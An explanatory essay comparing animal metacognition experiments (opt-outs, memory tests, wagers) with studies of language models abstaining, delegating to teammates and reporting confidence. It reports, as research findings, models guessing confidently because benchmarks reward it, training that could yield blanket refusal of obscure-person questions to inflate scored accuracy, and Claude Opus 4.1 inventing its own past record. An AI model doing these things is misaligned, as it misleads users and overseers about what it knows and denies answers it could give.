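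Language models have often been trained under these terms. A model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In later training, it writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage is the closest thing a language model has to an animal's reinforcement history. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess. In the first section's notation, s/R is zero, so answering has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

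*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models confidently state false things partly because developers want them to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing. Most of the popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for abstaining, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Abstaining scores zero. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above 75%. If t is two thirds, a wrong answer loses two points, the same terms as for the imaginary monkey whose timeouts each deprived it of two pellets.

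Some developers have used similar payoffs in training itself. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstaining therefore has a higher expected score than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

These rewards make abstention worthwhile, but they don't determine how a model decides when to abstain. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about famous people and 20% of those about obscure people. It answers 50 of each, scored as in *TruthRL*.

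| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 55 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 55% |
| Declines every question about obscure people | 45 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 90% |
| Also answers the ten obscure questions it knows | 55 | 5 | 40 | 50 | 92% |

Training could easily produce the behaviour in the second row. The model would only need to learn that "I don't know" scores better than an answer when a question is about someone obscure. Its accuracy would rise from 55% to 90%, a very large chosen-test advantage, without any check on what it knows about the particular person. This trained refusal is the counterpart of a conditioned opt-out in an animal.

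The behaviour in the third row earns a higher score, so training also gives the model some incentive to tell apart the obscure questions it can and can't answer. Whether it learns to do so depends on whether it has a usable internal signal of what it knows and whether training continues long enough for the extra ten points to matter. Testing this requires comparing questions within the same category, because the overall rise in accuracy comes almost entirely from declining the whole category.

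## Memory tests that monkeys and rats may take or decline

In the dolphin and pixel-density experiments, the stimulus made a trial hard, and an onlooker could hear or see it as well as the animal could. Memory tests improve on this because the experimenter can keep the test the same while the animal's memory changes. A monkey may remember a picture on one trial and forget it on the next. If it declines only the test it would have failed, the test's appearance can't be the reason, because the two tests look alike.

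### Deciding before the test appears

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, gave two monkeys a test of this kind on a touchscreen. Each trial had four steps:

1. The monkey studied a clip-art image.
2. The image disappeared and the monkey waited.
3. The monkey chose whether to take a memory test or decline it.
4. If it took the test, it had to pick out the studied image from among distractors. The right image earned a favourite food and a distractor earned nothing. If it declined, it got a less preferred food for certain.

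On a third of the trials, the monkey could not decline the test at step 3. The monkeys did better on the tests they chose to take than on these forced tests.

Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, recalls that other researchers came to treat this design as the gold standard, partly because Hampton had thought carefully about simpler explanations. The order of steps 3 and 4 addresses one of these, response competition. Natua had all three paddles in front of him at once, so when he had no strong tendency towards either answer, hesitating could have given him more time to press the third.

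Hampton's monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before they saw the test images, so the decline response didn't compete with reaching for an image. Deciding early also prevented the monkeys from using their own behaviour during the test as a cue. If the images were already visible, a monkey could learn to decline whenever it looked back and forth between them.

Hampton noted that pigeons had failed when they had to judge their memory before the test. In his 2009 review, he pointed out that most experiments on animal metacognition still offered the test and the option to decline it at the same time.

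### What the comparison measures

Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 of 100 trials and guesses among four images on the rest. It is always right when it remembers. If it had to take every test, it would get 70 right, the 60 it remembers plus a quarter of the other 40. Now suppose it may decline 40 of the tests.

| Which tests it declines | Remembered tests it takes | Forgotten tests it takes | Accuracy on chosen tests |
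|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at random | 36 | 24 | 70% |
| 30 forgotten, 10 remembered | 50 | 10 | 88% |
| All 40 forgotten | 60 | 0 | 100% |

The monkey declines equally often in all three rows, so its accuracy rises only if it declines the right tests.

The comparison also gives an estimate of how the animal would have done on the tests it declined. Let F be accuracy on forced tests, C accuracy on chosen tests and t the share of tests the animal takes when it has a choice. Its accuracy on the tests it declined would have been

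D = (F − tC)/(1 − t).

In the middle row, F is 0.70, C is 0.875 and t is 0.6, so D is about 44%. The monkey would have got fewer than half of the declined tests right, compared with 88% of those it took.

This calculation assumes that the forced tests are a fair sample of all the tests, which they might not be. If a monkey is annoyed at losing the option to decline and tries less hard, F will be too low, and the monkey will seem selective even if it declines at random. Hampton also manipulated the monkeys' memories, which provided evidence that doesn't rely on forced tests.

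### Longer waits and missing pictures

Hampton varied how long the monkeys had to wait, using delays that were new to them. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, as the delay grew, accuracy fell and the monkeys declined more often, but their accuracy held up when they were free to decline. Griffin's commentary published alongside the study, *Animals know more than we used to think*, reports that the monkeys almost always took the test after 15 to 30 seconds. After two to four minutes, one monkey always declined and the other declined much more often than before.

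However, the length of the wait is a public cue, so a monkey could learn that it tends to fail after long waits and decline for that reason. Using new delays helps because the monkeys had no history of reward at those lengths, but they could still pick up the rule during the experiment. The behavior of the monkey that always declined after the longest delays doesn't help decide between the explanations. If it had declined only some of those tests, Hampton could have checked whether they were the ones it had forgotten.

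Hampton also ran trials in which the monkey never saw a picture to remember. It still had to decide whether to take a test, and if it took one, it could only guess. The monkeys tended to decline, and Subias and colleagues report that monkeys in several later studies did the same.

On an ordinary trial, a monkey may fail to remember the picture because a noise distracted it or because it was busy scratching an itch. It could learn to decline after noises and itches without consulting its memory. Trials in which the experimenter leaves out the picture address this problem, because the monkey then has nothing to remember even if nothing distracted it. An onlooker could see that the picture was missing, but if such trials are rare, the monkey has had little opportunity to learn from rewards what to do on them.

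Crystal thinks neither result requires metacognition. He and Foote applied their fading-trace model to these data. A long wait leaves a faint trace and a missing picture leaves none, so the model predicts that the animals will decline more often in both cases.

### Rats judging the length of a sound

Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, adapted Hampton's design and claimed the first demonstration of metacognition in rats. The rats judged whether a noise was short or long. The noise lasted one of eight durations, from 2 to 8 seconds, each about 22% longer than the one before. The four shortest counted as short and the four longest as long, so the hardest noises to classify were those of 3.62 and 4.42 seconds, on either side of the boundary.

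After the noise, two holes in the wall lit up. The rat could poke its nose into one to bring out two levers, one for "short" and one for "long", or into the other to cancel the test. On forced tests, only the hole that brought out the levers lit up.

A rat got six pellets for a right answer and three for declining, so declining was the better choice only if its chance of being right was below 50%. A rat could be right 50% of the time by guessing.

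Three rats declined some of the tests, and they declined hard ones more often. As the noises got harder to judge, their accuracy fell further on tests they had to take than on tests they chose to take. According to Putanumonit's blog post about the experiment, *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022), another five rats didn't decline. This makes it hard to say how common the ability to monitor uncertainty is, but the five rats didn't necessarily lack it. Guessing earned as much reward on average as declining, so a rat that knew exactly when it was unsure would have lost nothing by taking every test.

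The experiment resembles Hampton's but is weaker in two ways. It tests perception as much as memory, because noises close to 4 seconds are hard on every trial. And, as Putanumonit suggests, the rats may have treated medium-length noises as a third category, an objection that also applies to Natua's tones.

The early decision also does less to rule out response competition in the rats than in Hampton's monkeys. The monkeys could not prepare a response, because they hadn't seen where the studied image would appear. The rats knew which lever meant "short" and which meant "long", so a rat could be leaning towards one of them as soon as the noise ended. A rat that wasn't leaning towards either might be more likely to poke its nose into the hole for declining the test. Response competition could therefore begin before the levers came out.

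Before Foote and Crystal accepted that the 2008 model could explain their results, they had planned to test whether the rats would immediately use the decline response in a new task. In her doctoral dissertation, *Play It Again* (2010), Foote tried a different method, which let rats choose to hear a difficult noise again.

### Rats remembering smells

Victoria Templer and colleagues gave nine rats a test that depended more clearly on memory. A rat dug in a cup of scented sand and then, after a delay, had to find the same scent among four cups. According to WGBH's *From rats to humans, a brain knows when it can't remember* (2017), the matching cup held a whole Froot Loop, a piece of sweetened cereal, and the other three held nothing. When the rat was allowed to decline the test, it could go to a clearly marked cup that always held a quarter of a Froot Loop. The rats were more accurate on tests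 they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take.

In this task, a smell that is the right answer on one trial can be a wrong answer on another, so a rat can't succeed just by learning to avoid the middle of a scale, as it could with medium-length noises. It might still find some smells harder to remember than others and decline when it meets those.

Response competition is a bigger problem here than in Hampton's experiment. The rat chose between searching the scented cups and going to the marked one. If it recognised a scent, it would probably start digging. If it didn't, only the marked cup particularly attracted it, so it could end up there without judging its memory. The researchers responded to explanations based on learned cues mainly by changing the test conditions, which belongs with the experiments on transfer.

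### Monkeys remembering an order

Remembering which of two events came first takes more than remembering the events. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports an experiment on whether six monkeys could monitor this kind of memory too. On each trial, a monkey saw five photographs in a row, drawn from a set of 6,000. Half a second after the last one, two of the five appeared together, and the monkey had to touch the one it had seen first. On two thirds of the trials, it could decline the test by touching a thumbs-down symbol. On the rest, it had to touch a tick symbol and take the test.

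The task is easier when more photographs came between the two being tested. For example, remembering that the first photograph came before the fifth is easier than remembering that the third came before the fourth. The monkeys declined the test more often when the two photographs had been shown close together in the sequence, and they were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take.

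This is a clever way to vary difficulty because the test screen shows two unrelated photographs whether the test is easy or hard. The monkey could judge the difficulty only by using its memory of the list.

Unlike Hampton's monkeys, these monkeys saw the photographs while deciding. To limit response competition, the researchers made the photographs unresponsive to touch until the monkey had touched the tick, so it could not answer before it had a chance to decline. But a monkey with a strong urge to touch a photograph might also be quicker to touch the tick that unlocked them, so this remedy is less complete than hiding the photographs.

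The researchers also considered whether the monkeys were responding to something simpler than their memory for order. Later photographs in the list should leave stronger memories, so monkeys that judged only the strength of each memory should have treated early and late pairs differently. They compared pairs whose photographs were equally far apart in the list and found no reliable difference. But one of the three comparisons was very close to significant (p = 0.051), and six monkeys are too few to rule out a modest effect.

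A right answer earned two pellets and declining earned one, so the break-even point was again 50%, the same as chance. The break-even point also equaled chance in the rats' smell test, where a quarter of a Froot Loop is worth taking only if the chance of being right is below 25%, and a rat picking one of four cups at random is right 25% of the time. If food were all that mattered, none of these animals would gain anything by declining when they had completely forgotten.

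The monkeys also got a ten-second timeout for a wrong answer, which raises the break-even point as the previous section described. If a monkey earns one pellet every ten seconds on average, it misses about one pellet during a timeout, and it should decline whenever its chance of being right is below two thirds. A monkey that often forgets the order therefore has a good reason to decline after all.

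After declining a test, a monkey had to touch a red bar to get its pellet. Before the experiment, the researchers adjusted the number of touches required for monkeys that declined too rarely or too often. They wanted every monkey to decline between 30% and 70% of the tests, because they could learn nothing about the memory of a monkey that always or never declined. The overall rate of declining therefore depended partly on these adjustments, but they gave the monkey no information about which tests to decline.

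### What the chosen-test advantage leaves open

If the forced tests are a fair sample, higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced ones shows that the animal's decision depends on something that predicts whether it will be right. When the animal decides before seeing the test, as in Hampton's experiment, this predictor must already be present during the delay, so it can't be the difficulty of the test images or the animal's hesitation over them.

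An animal that declines a test could still be responding to a distraction, the length of the wait or some other public cue. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) addresses the criticism that trained animals may just have learned which tests to decline. The noisy-perception models from the previous section also produce a chosen-test advantage without representing uncertainty.

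In the more recent *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, six monkeys judged their memory either during the delay or at the test. Some tasks relied on working memory, which the monkey has to keep active throughout the delay. Others relied on familiarity, the sense of having seen something before, which arises when the picture reappears. The monkeys' judgements were accurate at both times in both kinds of task, and most accurate at the test in familiarity tasks.

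One would expect this if the monkeys were using the memory itself, because the test picture gives them a sense of familiarity that they can't fully have beforehand. But judging at the test also lets them use their own hesitation, and it may bring back response competition. Hesitation and response competition don't as easily explain the accurate judgements during the delay.

Hampton's review describes three ways an animal might use its memory to decide whether to take a test. It might detect that a memory is present without being aware of what the memory is of. It might call up the picture and decide according to how vivid it is. Or it might remember the occasion on which it saw the picture. In all three cases the animal would decline tests when it had forgotten the picture, so comparing chosen and forced tests can't show which way it uses its memory.

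Hampton and Crystal also set different standards for what counts as monitoring. A monkey might learn from its rewards to take the test when its memory trace is strong and to decline when it is weak. Hampton sees no reason why an animal shouldn't learn to respond to its own memory as it learns to respond to a light. He considers monitoring private because the animal has access to information an onlooker lacks, and learning to use that information doesn't make it less private. Crystal and Foote set a stricter standard, which requires a second representation in addition to the memory itself.

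## Language models allowed to abstain or delegate

Researchers can only estimate how a monkey would have done on a memory test it declined, but a language model can take the same test twice, because it carries nothing over from one prompt to the next unless the experimenter includes it. Kumaran and colleagues made models answer questions and later offered them the same questions with the option to decline.

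### The same questions with and without a way out

They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, and had a smaller model write three wrong options for each. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. A model with no information about the award can still rule out Golden Gate, so guesses should be right more than a quarter of the time.

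In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. In the second phase, they could also pick a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1% (30.0/43.4).

This is a chosen-test advantage of 5.4 percentage points. The formula from the previous section gives its accuracy on the declined questions, supposing that its forced answers had stood:

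D = (0.637 − 0.300)/0.566 ≈ 0.60.

Out of 1,000 questions, the numbers look like this:

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 434 questions it answered | 300 | 134 | 69% |
| 566 questions it declined (estimated) | 337 | 229 | 60% |

By abstaining, GPT-4o avoided about 229 mistakes and gave up about 337 right answers. If it had known exactly which answers were wrong, it could have abstained equally often, avoided all 363 mistakes and given up 203 right answers. It did only slightly better than it would have by abstaining at random.

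The estimate is rough because, on 18% of the questions, adding the fifth option changed which of the other four GPT-4o rated highest.

The other three models were about as selective, although they abstained at very different rates.

| Model | Forced accuracy | Declined | Accuracy on chosen questions | Estimated accuracy on declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 60% |
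| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 59% |

(The last two columns follow from the shares of right, wrong and declined answers that Kumaran and colleagues report. They also state accuracies on chosen questions of 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, which don't match those shares.)

DeepSeek declined more than four fifths of the questions, including hundreds that it would probably have got right.

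### What predicted abstention

To find out what the decision to abstain depended on, the researchers tried to predict it from several measures. One was the model's confidence, taken from its answer probabilities in the first phase, before it could abstain. Another was the question's difficulty, measured as the share of 20 runs, with the answer options shuffled, in which GPT-4o answered correctly. They also used a score for how closely the question matched text on Wikipedia, and ten numbers summarising its topic and wording.

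For GPT-4o, confidence was by far the best predictor of whether it would abstain. It was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain for each 0.1 increase in confidence. In a statistical model with all the predictors, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any other. Difficulty added very little once confidence was included (p = 0.053).

This makes it less likely that GPT-4o was just declining questions on certain topics. But the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the questions' text representations, so the model could have used an unmeasured feature of the questions. The result was also less clear for Gemma, whose abstentions still depended on difficulty after the researchers accounted for confidence.

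Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. They call this its implicit threshold because nobody had told it to use one. The exact figure is uncertain, since the coefficients they list for a simpler statistical model, with confidence as the only predictor, imply a threshold of 56%.

Confidence was the best predictor of whether GPT-4o would abstain, but still a weak one. On a scale where 0 is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.106. GPT-4o often answered when its confidence was low and abstained when it was high.

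GPT-4o could have been right on about 94% of the questions it answered, instead of 69%, if it had declined the 566 on which it was least confident. This estimate assumes that the AUROC of 0.90 the researchers report for GPT-4o's confidence holds for the test questions, and that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.62, which the researchers report for Gemma in one analysis, the figure would be only 73%.

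Modest selection could mean that a model has a good signal but uses it poorly, or that the signal is weak and the model already uses most of the information in it. For GPT-4o, the high AUROC and the loose link between confidence and abstention both suggest the first explanation.

### Telling the model how sure to be

Experimenters vary the rewards they offer animals, but Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a confidence threshold instead. Each model had to estimate, without writing it down, the probability that its answer was right. It was supposed to answer if that probability was above the threshold and choose option 5 if it was below. Option 5 now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The researchers ran all 1,000 questions at 11 thresholds, from 0% to 100%.

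GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by about 1.1 percentage points for every 10 points of threshold. The threshold and the model's confidence in the first phase had effects of similar size, as one would expect if the model compared the two.

It didn't compare them accurately, though. If C is GPT-4o's confidence in per cent, the fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain is

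T = 1.80C − 97.6.

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold equaled its confidence (T = C). At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. At 54% confidence, the formula gives a threshold of about zero, so GPT-4o would abstain half the time even when told to answer if it had any confidence at all. DeepSeek followed the instruction much more closely, with a threshold of about 76% at 80% confidence.

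Gemma almost never abstained with the original wording, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at the 100% threshold. This adjustment affected how often Gemma abstained but not which questions it should abstain on. The extra touches of the red bar had the same effect in the monkeys' test of order.

### How the design compares with the animal experiments

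Kumaran and colleagues' models saw the four answers and the option to abstain together and chose among them in a single step, whereas Hampton's monkeys decided whether to take the test before they saw the test images. Competition between the possible responses could therefore explain why the models abstained.

The arithmetic of token probabilities shows how this could happen. Suppose "5", the option to abstain, always gets a score of 2. When the model knows the answer, the correct option gets a score of 4 and the other three get 0. After the softmax, the correct option has a probability of 84% and "5" has 11%, so the model answers. When it doesn't know, the four answer options get scores of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. Now "5" has 49% and the best answer only 18%, so the model abstains. It abstains on the questions it can't answer, and its confidence on the forced test would predict when it does so,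 even though the score for "5" is the same on every question.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that success at a task doesn't by itself show that a model represents its own states. Much like critics of the animal research, they call for experiments in which a model that represents its own states would behave differently from one that doesn't. A correlation between confidence and abstention isn't enough, because both kinds of model would be expected to show it.

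Kumaran and colleagues have some evidence that abstaining involves more than competition. Adding the fifth option changed the models' preferences among the other four more on questions the models declined than on those they answered. DeepSeek kept its favourite from the first phase on 92% of the questions it answered, but on only 67% of those it declined. The researchers suggest that the model reassesses the options when its confidence is low. But changing the prompt also alters a weak preference more easily than a strong one, even if the model reassesses nothing.

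Better evidence is that, in all four models, verbal confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for answer-probability confidence. If abstaining depended only on how far the best answer was ahead of the other three, verbal confidence should have added nothing. However, response competition also depends on how strong the best answer is compared with "5", which the forced test doesn't measure. Verbal confidence might partly reflect that.

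The false warning that some questions might have no correct option causes a separate problem in the second phase, because "5" could mean either "none of these is right" or "I don't know". A model that picked "5" because it thought no option was right would be giving an incorrect primary response. The threshold experiment avoids this problem by making "5" a request for advice.

The second phase also set no reward or penalty for any response, though it told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without payoffs, there is no correct abstention rate. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, GPT-4o's threshold of 77% would be right if a wrong answer lost 3.3 points, and Gemma's threshold of about 38% would be right if it lost 0.6. The models' very different abstention rates may therefore reflect different implicit penalties for mistakes. It is fairer to compare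 how well each model chose which questions to decline.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman gave models a clearer reason to decline. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. Before the game, the model sees a record of which of 50 earlier questions the teammate got right. The teammate is simulated, so the experimenter can set its accuracy.

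A model should delegate to a teammate who is right 40% of the time whenever the model's own chance of being right is below 40%. Unlike a model that can only abstain, it therefore has a correct threshold, the teammate's accuracy, which it can estimate from the teammate's record.

Ackerman tested 17 models on multiple-choice and short-answer versions of both SimpleQA and GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. The models first took a baseline test with no option to delegate. If a model monitors what it knows, it should mostly delegate the questions it got wrong on this test.

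A model could also delegate questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore measured partial correlations, which show how closely two things are related after removing what other variables can predict. These variables included the question's topic and length, the type of answer it required, the share of its characters that weren't letters and, for GPQA, how hard people had rated it.

The partial correlation between delegating a question and having got it wrong was never higher than about 0.3. Many models had a correlation reliably above zero on at least one of the four sets of questions, but few did on all four.

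To illustrate the effect of a correlation of 0.3, suppose a model and its teammate are each right half the time, and the model delegates half the questions. If it delegates at random, the team gets 50% right. If it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong, the team gets 75%. With a correlation of 0.3, the team gets 57.5%.

In practice, most models didn't gain even this much. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than either the model or the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

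### Separating the signal from its use

A model that is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to delegate, so comparing delegation with correctness underestimates how well the model uses whatever confidence it has. For models that provided token probabilities, Ackerman also looked at entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across the options. With four options, entropy in bits ranges from 0, when all the probability is on one option, to 2, when each has 25%. If one option has 97% and the others have 1% each, entropy is about 0.24.

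On the multiple-choice sets, most of these models delegated more often when their baseline entropy was high. The partial correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model. This suggests that some models use an internal signal related to their token probabilities, but either they use it inconsistently or other factors also affect when they delegate.

Surface features were one such reason, and were often at least as closely related to the decision as entropy or correctness was. The models frequently used them wrongly. Nearly 30% of the features that reliably made models delegate more were signs of questions they were better at. For instance, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them.

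Some models were also reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman thinks this may explain why GPT-5 did poorly. A model with this bias could monitor its knowledge well and still get a low score, like the person who rarely escaped in the pixel-density experiment.

Differences in bias also help explain why results varied so much across question sets. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* gives earlier results from the same games. This preliminary report measured how much delegating improved the accuracy of 11 models. Eight improved on multiple-choice GPQA, but only two on short-answer SimpleQA. GPT-4o failed to improve because it delegated too little, and Claude 3 Haiku because it delegated too much. When the report instead measured whether models delegated the right questions, results were much more alike across the sets. The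 gap in accuracy gains therefore may not mean that models judge their reasoning better than their memory for facts. In the final study, neither the type of question nor the answer format made a significant difference.

Some models explained their decisions when Ackerman's prompt didn't restrict them to a one-letter response. Claude Opus 4.1 kept fairly good track of its teammate's record, but it sometimes invented its own record because the prompt didn't include it. It claimed in one explanation to have answered 11 of the 50 questions correctly, and in another to have answered 32 correctly. These explanations illustrate why Ackerman relies on what models do instead of what they say about it.

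### Deciding first and passing for points

The main version of the game also allows response competition, because the model chooses between giving an answer and delegating. Ackerman addressed this with a version in which the model first chooses only whether to answer. If it chooses to, it gets the question again and answers it. A few models that had done well in the main game still tended to delegate when their entropy was high, but the effect was smaller. This suggests that competition may explain part of the result, but probably not all.

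The decision whether to answer is less separate from the answer itself than in Hampton's experiment, because the model has already seen the question and the options when it decides. It can compute a likely answer without writing it down, just as a rat can lean towards one lever before the levers come out.

Ackerman also tried a version without a teammate, in which a right answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost one and passing earned nothing. These payoffs resemble those in many animal experiments. The overall pattern of results was similar, but passing was more closely related to the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Explicit payoffs therefore don't stop a model from relying on how hard a question looks.

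### The Second Chance Game

People can feel sure they know a word without being able to recall it. So knowing that one can answer a question is different from knowing what one's answer will be, and Ackerman tested the second ability separately.

In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the baseline test and is told, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong. It has to give a different answer, but the prompt doesn't include the old one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid saying it.

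Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. As a control, Ackerman told them that their earlier response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. If a model changes a share n of its answers in this condition and a share g in the game, its score is

(g − n)/(1 − n).

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the control condition and 50% in the game scores 0.375, and one that always changes its answer in the game scores 1. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

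A model could also score above zero by picking an option at random, picking an implausible one or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for signs of each strategy in the models that provided token probabilities. A model that picks at random should be right no more often than chance on questions it originally got wrong. One that picks implausible options should avoid its original second choice, and one that adds noise should have higher entropy in the game. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had raised scores on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain.

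Another possible explanation is that the model has learned a pattern from ordinary text, in which someone who learns that an answer is wrong usually gives the second most plausible answer next. The model would then move from its first choice to its second without representing the first as its own, because it would only need to treat the feedback as evidence against the most obvious answer. Researchers could test this by asking questions on which a model's usual answer differs from the one most other models give, and seeing which of the two it avoids.

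The models were also more likely to change an answer if they had been unsure of it at baseline. This makes sense if the feedback simply shifts the choice between closely matched options. It is harder to explain if the model is recalling or simulating its earlier answer, because its most confident answers should then be the easiest to identify and avoid.

### A perceptual test for artificial agents

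The questions in these experiments test knowledge and reasoning, whereas Natua had to judge a stimulus. In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) gave AI systems a task closer to his. The systems had to tell two stimuli apart and could decline to answer. They were rewarded for right answers and punished for wrong ones. The researchers varied how similar the stimuli were and measured how often the systems declined at each level of similarity.

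They tested deep reinforcement learning agents (neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards) and vision-language models (which process images as well as text). They found "some limited evidence" that these systems monitored their uncertainty.

The reinforcement learning agents are a useful comparison because they are built to learn from rewards. If such an agent declined mostly when the stimuli were similar, the associative models could explain this as easily as they explain Natua's opt-outs. With an agent, though, researchers have a complete record of its rewards and can examine the network to see what it learned.

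### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. Kumaran and colleagues' main results come from GPT-4o, and the newest models in Ackerman's study date from August 2025. At a conference in 2026, Ackerman presented results for the same 17 models and listed testing new ones as future work. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of either study on models released that year.

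*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) is the closest recent work. It measures the metacognitive sensitivity of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 with meta-d′, and uses signal detection theory to measure whether the models adjusted their decisions to uncertainty and risk. It extends the methods to somewhat newer models but doesn't repeat the abstention or delegation experiments.

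A replication would also need a different design, because many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kumaran and colleagues had their models respond with a single token, to isolate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty that arises during reasoning. A model that reasons first can attempt the question twice and decline if its answers differ, as if a monkey could try the test before choosing whether to take it. It might decline more accurately than GPT-4o did, but it would be using its written work as a cue, and anyone who read that work could do the same.

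Reasoning also makes answer probabilities less informative. In Ackerman's study, models that reasoned first put nearly all their probability on one option, which left little variation in entropy to compare with their decisions. Such a model has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so researchers would need to measure its uncertainty while it is still reasoning.

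## Wagers by animals and confidence reports by language models

In a wagering experiment, the animal takes every test and bets on its answer, so each trial yields both an answer and a confidence judgment. Experimenters can compare the bets on right answers directly with the bets on wrong ones. They don't have to estimate how the animal would have done on tests it skipped, as they do when it can decline tests.

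Language models that state their confidence in each answer provide the same pair of measurements. A monkey can lose its bet, but a model usually faces no penalty for stating high confidence.

### Betting before or after the test

*A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) describes a betting task with tokens. A monkey sees a picture and then has to pick it out from four. A high bet wins three tokens if the monkey is right and loses three if it is wrong, while a low bet wins one token either way. When the monkey has collected enough tokens, it gets food. The monkey bets either just after answering, before any feedback, or just after seeing the picture, before the test.

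Subias and colleagues point out that having a monkey bet either before or after it answers prevents response competition. A monkey that bets afterward has already answered, and one that bets beforehand, as Hampton's monkeys did, can't yet see the pictures it will choose from.

In earlier studies, animals bet either before answering or after. Morgan, Kornell and colleagues (2013) tested both orders in *Retrospective and Prospective Metacognitive Judgments in Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*. In both, their monkeys bet high more often when they got the answer right. Ferrigno and colleagues, summarising this and similar experiments, report that monkeys tend to do this.

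The two orders give the monkey different information, though. Before the test, it can judge only by how well it remembers the picture. Afterwards, it also knows how similar the four options were and how long it took to choose. Ferrigno and colleagues found that monkeys betting after the test bet high less often when the wrong pictures resembled the right one. This held even when the monkeys chose correctly, and after the researchers accounted for response time.

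People's confidence is also more closely related to their accuracy when they rate it after responding. *But I Was So Sure!* (Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń, 2016) found this with anagrams, although ratings made before responding were related to accuracy too. A bet placed after the response may therefore be more accurate, but it is harder to interpret, because a monkey could just be betting low whenever it has been slow to respond.

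Neither order rules out learning from reward. A monkey could learn to bet high when its memory trace is strong, much as Crystal and Foote think monkeys learn to decline when it is weak. Ferrigno and colleagues argue against this explanation with an experiment in which the pictures were either black or light grey. Monkeys bet high more often on the black pictures, although they remembered them no better, and lost rewards as a result.

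That is hard to explain if the monkeys have simply learned the most profitable bets. But animals can carry a useful habit into a situation where it no longer helps. The same monkeys remembered more complex and distinctive pictures more easily, so a monkey could have learned to bet high on pictures that stand out and then done the same with black ones.

### When the high bet pays

If p is the monkey's chance of being right, a high bet in the token game earns 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens on average. When p is above two thirds, this is more than the one token from a low bet.

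The calculation assumes that the monkey cares only about the average number of tokens. A monkey might mind losing a token more than it likes winning one, or it might enjoy gambling for its own sake. Either would change how sure it has to be before it bets high.

| The monkey's attitude | It bets high when its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Cares only about the average | 67% |
| Minds losing a token twice as much as it likes winning one | 78% |
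| Likes gambling as much as an extra token | 50% |
| Likes gambling as much as 2.5 extra tokens | 25% |

With four pictures to choose from, a monkey that has forgotten everything is still right 25% of the time. A monkey even slightly more willing to gamble than the one in the last row will therefore always bet high, and researchers can't learn anything about its memory from its bets.

As with opt-outs, how often a monkey bets high is therefore a poor measure of its confidence, and a better measure is whether it bets high more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

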